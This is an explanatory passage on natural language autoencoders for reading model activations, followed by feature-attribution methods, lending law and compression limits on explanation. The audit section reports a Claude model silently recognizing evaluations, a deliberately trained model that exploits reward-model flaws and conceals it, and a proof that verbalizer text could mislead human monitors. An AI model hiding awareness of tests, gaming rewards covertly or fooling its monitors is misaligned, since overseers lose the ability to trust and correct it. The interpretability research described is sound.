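$$L = \text{average of } \lVert h - r(z) \rVert^2$$

$h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description, $r(z)$ is the reconstructor's output, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor can be adjusted gradually to reduce this loss. The verbalizer has to choose words, so it is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm start.

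Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{reconstruction loss}}{\text{loss from always guessing the average activation}}$$

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The warm start typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

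The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. With the warm start, the text stayed readable, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their points made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

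### How much fits into a description

A description can carry far fewer bits than an activation. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits to store. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, so 300 words carry at most about 5,100 bits, or a thirteenth as much. Real sentences carry far less, because most sequences of words aren't English. Descriptions of this length therefore can't distinguish all possible activations.

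Many of the bits in an activation may be irrelevant, however. The last few bits of each number may have no effect on the model's next word, and the activations that real texts produce are only a tiny part of all possible lists of 4,096 numbers. An FVE of 0.7 shows that a short text can recover most of the variation between these activations, but the missing 30% may still matter. The loss weights all squared differences equally, so the text can omit a small difference that decides the model's answer with little effect on the score.

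Each description also covers only one layer at one position in the text. An NLA writes up to about 500 words and word pieces per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-word transcript would take several million words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full.

### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down has a secret it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

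To count such cases, the researchers read activations at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions indicated that the model recognized that it was being evaluated. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the rate was 16%, although the model never expressed the suspicion openly.

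The percentages depend on the choice of 50 points and are useful mainly for comparison. On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than checking the model's own written remarks did, because the random points usually missed the short passage containing the remark. But as expected, the measure fell or stayed level when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, and rose when they pushed the activations toward a direction associated with being tested.

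Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. The benchmark result can be read this way, since one of the flagged descriptions, "Consistent with swebench task format", could mean only that the model recognized a famous set of problems.

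In a second study, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it in the model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's responses during training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 such flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent acting as auditor then had to work out the single motive behind the model's dozens of odd habits.

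Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for reading the model's internals. Explanations from an NLA that read activations just before the middle of the network mentioned the reward-model flaws. When an NLA read activations two-thirds of the way through, its explanations mentioned individual habits but not what connected them. When the auditor could search the invented documents directly, the search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

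NLAs have been most convincing when they led to a hypothesis that researchers could confirm another way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with untranslated answers.

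### What edited descriptions show about causes

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They tested this apparent plan in three steps:

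1. Replace everything connected with the rabbit in the description: "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrots" becomes "cheese".
2. Run the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, and subtract the first result from the second. The difference, $\Delta$, is a direction that should mean "mouse instead of rabbit".
3. Add this direction to the model's real activation at the line break, and let the model finish the poem.

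The new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push relative to the length of the activation. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the line ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half of the time, and some of the results were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

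The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The instructions to Opus 4.6 included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of that line, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations. Although the edit named no number to choose, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a push in a random direction.

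These results show that the reconstructor connects words with directions that can change the model's behavior. They are weaker evidence that the original description explained the original output. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may react to it as it would to a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The state the researchers changed affects the choice, but it could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a bias toward certain answers.

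The experiments also have practical weaknesses. Replacing the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited poem description had no effect on Opus 4.6, though the same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. The preference for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Useful descriptions with false details

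The description of the carrot poem also quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such confabulations are common. Their rate stays roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. General claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words were more likely to be true.

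In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's procedure on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages both increased as training improved reconstruction. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of their claims. One text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description of the activation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

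The same descriptions were still informative enough that another language model, reading only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A wrong name can help with such a task, and with reconstruction, if it is the right kind of name. The judges compared the claims with the text, not with the computation, so an unsupported claim may also reflect an association made by the model being described.

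### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that more accurate reconstruction would not solve the problem, because reconstruction tests whether a description leads to the right activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. They imagine a description claiming that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, the verbalizer could drop the second claim, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction score would hardly change.

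*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a reconstruction score, however high, cannot rule out that a verbalizer's text misleads human readers. Suppose the verbalizer writes "French" whenever an activation concerns Russian, and vice versa, and the reconstructor has learned the swap. The reconstructions are as good as they would be without the swap, but a human who reads the text is wrong about the language every time.

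Denamganaï also measured what a reader can learn from real descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect, such as what the user had asked for, then made eight false versions by changing one or two details. A second language model read the NLA's description of an activation from the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account. The score works like the gain Mayne and colleagues used for self-explanations, except that the baseline is a description from an unrelated conversation instead of no description.

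Guessing would rank the true account above half of the false versions on average. If a reader ranks it above 56% of them with an unrelated description and above 61.5% with the right one, the right description has added 5.5 of the 44 percentage points between 56% and 100%, or about 12% of the possible gain.

That was the result for Qwen2.5-7B, while for Gemma-3-12B the gain was about 25%. Reading the conversation itself gave 92% to 100%. The descriptions did much better when the false accounts came from other conversations, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. So they usually revealed which conversation an activation came from, but did little to help distinguish a true account of that conversation from a nearly true one. Private codes like the French and Russian swap were not the main cause, since a reconstructor trained with a different verbalizer worked just as well on Qwen's descriptions.

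A reader who has the conversation doesn't need an NLA to see what the user asked for. The harder test was whether an NLA could reveal something about the model's own processing, in this case whether a hint in a question had caused the model's answer. A probe could detect this in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could tell little from them about its influence.

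### Repairs

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reconstruction loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows it to "left or right" is informative, but it doesn't help a reconstructor that must give a single answer. For activations of length 1, the lowest loss it can expect is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Left and right cancel out, so $\mu$ is zero and the loss is 2, the same as with no description at all. The verbalizer earns nothing for a true but partial statement.

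Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the description "left or right" to identify the original as "right". Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help remove the noise, averaged over many noise levels. The table compares ordinary NLAs, which Lek and colleagues trained themselves, with Flow-NLAs for the same models. The last column shows how often a reader could correctly classify the source text, for instance by topic or tense, from the description.

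| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

The descriptions became more reliable and remained about as useful for classifying texts. But most of their claims still lacked support, and for two of the three models the descriptions became slightly worse at predicting whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. The new loss mainly stops confabulation from growing during training and doesn't directly reward truth.

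Zhao and colleagues tried a more direct reward. Their explainer tries to reconstruct the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstructed text. Training rewards the explainer when the answers are right and the text contains the right names and numbers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 61 out of 100, compared with 49 for the best earlier method. However, 28% of the reconstructed texts consisted largely of repetition, up from less than 1% before this training. The method also tries to recover what the model read, which may reveal little about what the model was doing with it.

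Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, plus a weighted blend of activations from earlier in the text. The reconstructor still had to recover only layer 24. Some information is easier to find in earlier layers than in the one an NLA was trained on. For six versions of Qwen3-8B with secret words, an ordinary NLA trained on layer 24 named the word more reliably when it received an activation from an earlier layer. The new verbalizer was better at recovering those words and at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted at layer 12.

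Bazzani and Mossing also used Claude Opus 4.8 to reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. Given a text about a Korean language program at Cornell, an ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one described only an "academic event or presentation announcement". When they supervised only the last 50 of 550 training steps, claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

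One test suggests that NLA descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things the model knows but doesn't report. Qwen3-8B had to guess an essay writer's native language, the period in which a book was written, or the age of a blog's author. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The much stronger Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an outside model can sometimes supply the same information more easily.

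A verbalizer can also help show what fine-tuning changed in a model, by describing the result of subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this on models trained to hide a secret word. Extra training on such differences raised the share of descriptions that named the word from 9% to 36% for new copies of Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 6% to 10% for Gemma-3-12B. In a separate test on models trained to give harmful advice, NLAs identified the change less well than Activation Oracles or a method that needs no training.

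None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes helped to determine whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on that test rose during the first 100 training steps and then stayed flat. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, because it detected a hint's influence in activations whose descriptions omitted that influence.

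## What is lost when a decision is explained by its most important features

Any short explanation of a decision has to leave something out. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives the example of a network that uses a hundred descriptors of a mortgage applicant to decide whether to approve the loan. An explanation with all hundred descriptors and the network's weights would not be very useful, so the explanation includes only the top one or two. Yampolskiy objects that this is inaccurate, because the other descriptors also contributed and the network might have decided differently without them.

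Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both comprehensible and 100% accurate, and he argues from data compression that such decisions must exist. By that standard, an explanation fails if it leaves out even a feature that barely changed the score. Barez and colleagues set a lower standard, requiring only the causally important factors and how they worked together. Whether an explanation that names two features can meet this lower standard depends on how the network combines all hundred.

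### How the top features are chosen

The best-known way to rank features uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of it to create a method called SHAP. The features are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the network's output for this applicant and its average output. The attribution of feature $i$ is

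$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over every set of features that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the network's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in that average when feature $i$ is also known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula averages the effect of revealing feature $i$ over all possible orders of revealing the features.

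Suppose a network scores applicants using only their income and debts, and its average score is 0. For one applicant, the average becomes 2 if only the income is known, −1 if only the debts are known, and −0.5 if both are known. If income is considered first, it adds 2 and the debts then subtract 2.5. If the debts are considered first, they subtract 1 and income then adds 0.5. Each feature's attribution is the average of its effects in the two orders, which is 1.25 for income and −1.75 for debts. The attributions add up to the applicant's score of −0.5.

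With a hundred features, each attribution is an average over $2^{99}$ sets, so programs estimate it from a sample of those sets. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum, only this formula has three properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the network changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before.

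*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this proof doesn't specify how to treat the features that aren't known yet. Suppose a network uses only debts, and people with low incomes tend to have high debts. If $v(S)$ averages over people with the same income as the applicant, then learning the income changes the expected score, and income gets part of the credit although the network doesn't use it. If $v(S)$ averages over everyone, income gets none. The choice can change which features rank highest.

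LIME, an older method, builds the limit on length into the calculation. To explain how a classifier labeled a text, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete words at random, run the classifier on each shortened version, and look for a simple sum of word weights that gives similar outputs. They minimize

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{using at most } K \text{ words in } g$$

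where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for version $z$, $g(z)$ is the sum of the weights of the chosen words that remain in it, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original. They suggest that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, they argue, no user can be expected to comprehend the prediction, even with every weight on display.

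A short list of features can still show that a classifier will fail on texts from other sources. One classifier distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that in one case it had relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

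### When the top two settle the outcome

Suppose the mortgage network simply adds up a hundred contributions and approves the loan if the total is above zero. For one applicant, the two largest contributions are −0.9 and −0.6, and the other 98 are +0.02 each. The total is

$$-0.9 - 0.6 + 98 \times 0.02 = +0.46$$

The network approves the loan, although both of the stated reasons count against the applicant. This is the situation that worries Yampolskiy.

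For another applicant, the two largest contributions are +3 and +2, and each of the others is between -0.01 and +0.01. Together the others can change the total by at most 0.98, so the total stays above 4 and the network approves the loan regardless of their values. The short explanation is still incomplete, but it includes the features that determined the decision.

In general, the named features point to the actual outcome unless the omitted ones, taken together, outweigh them in the opposite direction. A reader can rule this out if

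$$\Bigl|\sum_{\text{named}} \phi_i\Bigr| > \sum_{\text{omitted}} |\phi_i|$$

The condition holds for the second applicant, where the left side is 5 and the right side is at most 0.98, but fails for the first, where the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1.96. It can fail even when the top features indicate the correct decision, because omitted features often cancel each other out. If half of the first applicant's small contributions were negative, the total would be −1.5 and the top two features would indicate the correct decision.

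The number of features matters as much as their size. With 50 small contributions instead of 98, the first applicant's total would be −0.5, and the outcome would match the stated reasons. With all 98, an explanation would have to name 89 of the 100 features to meet the condition. A simpler remedy is to add one line to the list, "all other features together: +1.96". The reader then knows that the top two features didn't decide the outcome, but not which features did.

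The share of real decisions that resemble the second applicant's has to be measured, and it differs from task to task. For the short messages that Doi and colleagues used, most of the model's answers didn't depend on any single word.

### When no list of features is enough

For both applicants, the network added up the contributions of the features. Suppose instead that the hundred features are yes-or-no answers, each as likely to be yes as no, and that the network approves the loan if the number of yeses is even. Knowing the top two answers, or even the top 99, would not help anyone predict the decision, because the remaining answers are equally likely to make the total even or odd.

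The Shapley formula still produces attributions. If an approval scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, the average score is 0.5. Whatever order the answers are revealed in, the expected score stays at 0.5 until the last one. Each feature comes last in 1/100 of the orderings, so for an approved applicant every attribution is 0.5/100 = 0.005. The attributions add up correctly, but they are all equal, so picking the top two would be arbitrary.

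Even the complete list of attributions doesn't show which rule a network uses. A second network could start with a score of 0.5, add 0.005 for every yes and subtract 0.005 for every no. An applicant who answers yes to everything scores 1 on both networks, and each feature's attribution is 0.005 on both. Changing one answer to no lowers the score to 0.99 on the second network and to 0 on the first.

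The even-number rule is easy to state in one sentence, so the explanation fails because it is a list of features, not because it is too short. No lender would want such a rule, but features often interact in milder ways. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, studied how badly a sum of separate contributions can represent them. They add up an explanation's errors over every subset of the features:

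$$\text{total error} = \sum_{S} \Bigl|\, f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Bigr|$$

Here $f(x_S)$ is the correct output when only the features in $S$ are present, $f(0)$ is the output when none are, and $\alpha_i$ is the contribution the explanation assigns to feature $i$.

This error can't always be zero. Suppose a lender gives an applicant one point for having both a salary and a bank account, and another for having both a bank account and a guarantor. An applicant with only the account scores 0, one with only the salary and guarantor scores 0, and one with all three scores 2. But an explanation that adds a separate contribution for each feature must give the third applicant the sum of the scores it gives the first two, so its errors on the three add up to at least 2. Crediting the account with 1 point and the others with nothing reaches that minimum.

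You et al. proved a lower bound of this kind for yes-or-no features that fall into three equal groups, where the output is one point if everything in the first two groups is present plus one point if everything in the last two is. When they computed the bound for increasing numbers of features, it grew roughly exponentially, though they did not prove that it always does. This growth is less serious than it sounds because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. With 30 features, an explanation that assigns zero to every feature is exactly right for all but 2,047 of about a billion subsets. However, the exceptions include the complete application, which is the case the applicant wants explained.

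They fix this by assigning points to groups of features. In the lender example, one point for "salary and account" and one for "account and guarantor" gives the correct score for every subset. They proved that if the correct output is a sum of $m$ products of features, $m$ groups are enough for zero error. This works well when there are few products. The even-number rule would need a group for every combination of the hundred features, or about $10^{30}$ groups.

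You and colleagues also built a network that works this way. It picks up to 20 groups of image patches, classifies the image from each group separately, and adds up the weighted results. The part that picks the groups has access to the whole image, so its choice could encode the answer, as the word selector's choice could for beer reviews. But another network, given only the shapes of the groups, predicted the label no better than chance. Making the network readable also made it less accurate. Its error rate on a set of photographs was 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network inside it. On questions about short texts, the rates were 36.6% and 31.8%.

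### Whether attributions tell an applicant what to change

An attribution of +0.2 for income doesn't mean that a higher income would help the applicant. Suppose the network's score is a sum of separate terms, and the term for income rises up to $60,000 and then falls. Someone who earns $70,000 may still get more from that term than the average applicant, which makes the attribution positive, even though a raise would lower their score.

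Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another widely used method.

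Imagine a user who sees only the attributions and has to decide whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Consider the rising network on which the user is least likely to be right, and likewise the falling one. The theorem states that

$$P(\text{right about the rising network}) + P(\text{right about the falling network}) \le 1$$

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin already reaches 1.

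The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the type of network is flexible enough to combine any behavior near the applicant with straight-line behavior elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are. The proof uses this flexibility to show that, for any behavior near the applicant and any attribution, some network has both. A network that rises near the applicant and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution.

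If a network is known to be linear, the second assumption fails and attributions become informative. Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear network sets each feature's attribution to its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A user who knows the average can work out the weight, and therefore whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output.

A worst-case theorem might not matter for the networks that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including credit approvals and handwritten digits. For 20 cases per dataset, they used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They then checked the predictions by changing the feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients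 did about as well as guessing in almost all of the tests. LIME and the plain gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, sometimes did much better than guessing on tables of data, but no better on images.

The reliable method is the one behind the counterfactual tests of language models, which is to change the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to find out whether a feature matters. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ after $n$ runs at random values is

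$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially when several features may matter in combination. For ten features and the same values, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A lender can run its network that many times for one loan application, but no one else has access to the network.

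### Selection as the purpose of an explanation

Many researchers on explanation would say that the explanation in Yampolskiy's example works as intended. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, found that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of what may be infinitely many, and their choice depends on the question. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some particular alternative.

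Comparing a decision with a specific alternative can shorten the list of causes without making it less accurate. If all the signs for the first mortgage applicant are reversed, the top two contributions are +0.9 and +0.6, the other 98 are −0.02 each, and the network refuses the loan with a total of −0.46. Compared with an average applicant, 98 features lowered this applicant's score. A neighbor who sent in the same application with a guarantor added, worth 0.5 points, would get the loan with a total of +0.04. If the applicant asks why the neighbor got a loan and they didn't, the guarantor is the whole answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with the point that one can completely explain a difference between two cases without knowing all the causes of either.

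*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubted that explanation is always a comparison, and thought that traditional theories could handle comparisons anyway. The paper still recommends comparisons for automated decisions because they are easier to produce than an account of the whole model. Rao (2025) supports this mathematically in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, which treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and shows that this function can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate near one case.

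Miller's reply answers Yampolskiy's complaint about incompleteness, but it works less well against misleading explanations, because someone has to choose the comparison. A lender could compare the applicant with whichever neighbor makes the refusal look most reasonable. Readers may not notice, since Miller also found that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), which compares six ways to explain a loan denial, predicts that people will value a short explanation more when the selected features fit their prior beliefs. It also argues that fuller explanations tend to reduce bias.

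A true comparison can also be bad advice. Under the even-number rule, a refused applicant could learn that the loan would have been approved if they had answered no to the question about owning a car. Changing any other single answer would also have led to approval, but an applicant who changes two answers at once would be refused again.

### What lenders have to tell applicants

Rao also proves that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. Rao suggests that some proposed rules implicitly require all three. Existing law on credit decisions mostly avoids this problem because it does not require an exact account of the model.

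In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to them. As of August 2026, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the "principal reasons". The Bureau sets no fixed number but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car. The lender needn't explain how a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

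For lenders that use a scoring system, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons, and allows others that give similar results. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. In effect, the lender chooses between two of Miller's comparisons, and they can disagree:

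| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 12 (shortfall 2) | 20 (shortfall 10) |
| Debts | 5 | 10 (shortfall 5) | 11 (shortfall 6) |

In this invented example, the main reason is debts under the first method and income under the second. The first method is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would have been enough to change the decision.

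The rule works well when a few features account for most of a decision, but not for the refused applicant with 98 small negative contributions. The lender is not allowed to leave out a principal reason, but there are 98 equal ones, and any four account for only about 4% of what counted against the applicant. Removing those four would raise the total from −0.46 to −0.38, which is still too low for approval. The applicant would have to remove 24 to get the loan.

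European law takes a different approach. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied.

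The privacy law's rules on automated decisions can apply even though the agency only supplied the score. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled in 2023 that such a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

An expert for the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The CJEU held that merely handing over a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Such explanations are exact but useless, which is one side of Yampolskiy's dilemma. The court also held that a company must explain its system even if the system is complicated.

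If the agency considers the information a trade secret, the agency must show it to the responsible authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National laws cannot rule out access to such information as a general rule. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

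The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by rerunning its model with altered data, without relying on attributions. Such an explanation could show the refused mortgage applicant that correcting any one of the 98 small weaknesses would have made no difference, which a list of four reasons would leave out.

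## Whether an exact explanation can be shorter than the network

A lender that leaves out too much can add more features to its list of reasons. Yampolskiy's argument from data compression is that for some decisions this never leads to a good explanation, because the list becomes as unwieldy as the network before it becomes exact. Yampolskiy reasons as follows:

1. A network's decision depends entirely on its input and its weights.
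2. An explanation is useful only if it is simpler than a printout of the whole network.
3. An exact explanation keeps all the information that is relevant to the decision.
4. Explaining a decision exactly is therefore a form of lossless compression, which means storing data in less space without losing any of it.
5. No method can losslessly compress all data, so some decisions have no explanation that is both exact and useful.

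Nothing in these steps depends on who receives the explanation. Yampolskiy accordingly expects the same problem when one AI system explains itself to another.

### The counting argument

The last step is a counting argument. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings: four with two bits, two with one bit, and the empty string. A lossless method must give each string its own code, or nobody could tell which string a code stands for. So at least one of the eight strings gets a code that is at least three bits long, which is no shorter than the original.

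The same is true at every length, because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones. Only $2^{n-9} - 1$ codes are at least ten bits shorter than the original, so fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened that much.

Compression programs still work well because the files people store have patterns that most strings lack. Texts repeat words, and photographs contain large areas of similar color. A program can shorten files like these while slightly lengthening the random-looking strings that people seldom store.

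### From strings to decisions

The counting argument proves that some strings cannot be compressed, but not that a trained network's weights or decisions are among them.

Some networks have a short exact description. Yampolskiy cites a Go program that learned to play without any human knowledge of the game. If its training is exactly repeatable, the rules of Go, the training code and the starting value of the random number generator are enough to reproduce every weight. This description is far shorter than the weights, but nobody could tell from reading it why the program made a particular move. For a language model, the description would have to include the training text, which usually takes up more space than the weights.

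Another flaw in the argument is that an exact explanation of one decision can be shorter than an exact explanation of the whole network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a credit model that could contain hundreds of rules, each of which is enough for a refusal. For example, the model might refuse anyone with a recent overdue payment and a high percentage of overdue accounts, whatever else is in the application. That rule exactly explains the refusal, even if the full model takes up several pages. An approval is harder to explain, because the applicant must meet none of the rules, but Rudin assumes that the lender only has to justify refusals.

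Even if a model is just a table of random decisions, we can make a short, exact statement about each one, such as "The model refuses applicants who give exactly these answers." But this statement doesn't help anyone predict the decision for an applicant who gives one different answer. An exact explanation has to be longer if it also covers other inputs, and how much longer depends on how many it covers.

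### The shortest program that matches a network

Rao begins with the most demanding case, in which an explanation has to match the network on every possible input. To measure its length, he uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given job. For a function $f$, it is

$$K(f) = \min\{\text{length of } p : p \text{ computes } f(x) \text{ for every input } x\}$$

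*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "01" repeated a million times. The string has two million characters, but one line of code can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because a translator of fixed length can run programs written in one language in another.

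By Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation that is simpler than the network by more than a fixed constant gives a different output from the network on at least one input. If such an explanation matched the network on every input, the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the network's outputs. That program would be shorter than the shortest program for the network, which is a contradiction.

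This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. Rudin argues similarly, without mathematics, that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, one could use the explanation and discard the model. She adds that the model would then have been interpretable in the first place.

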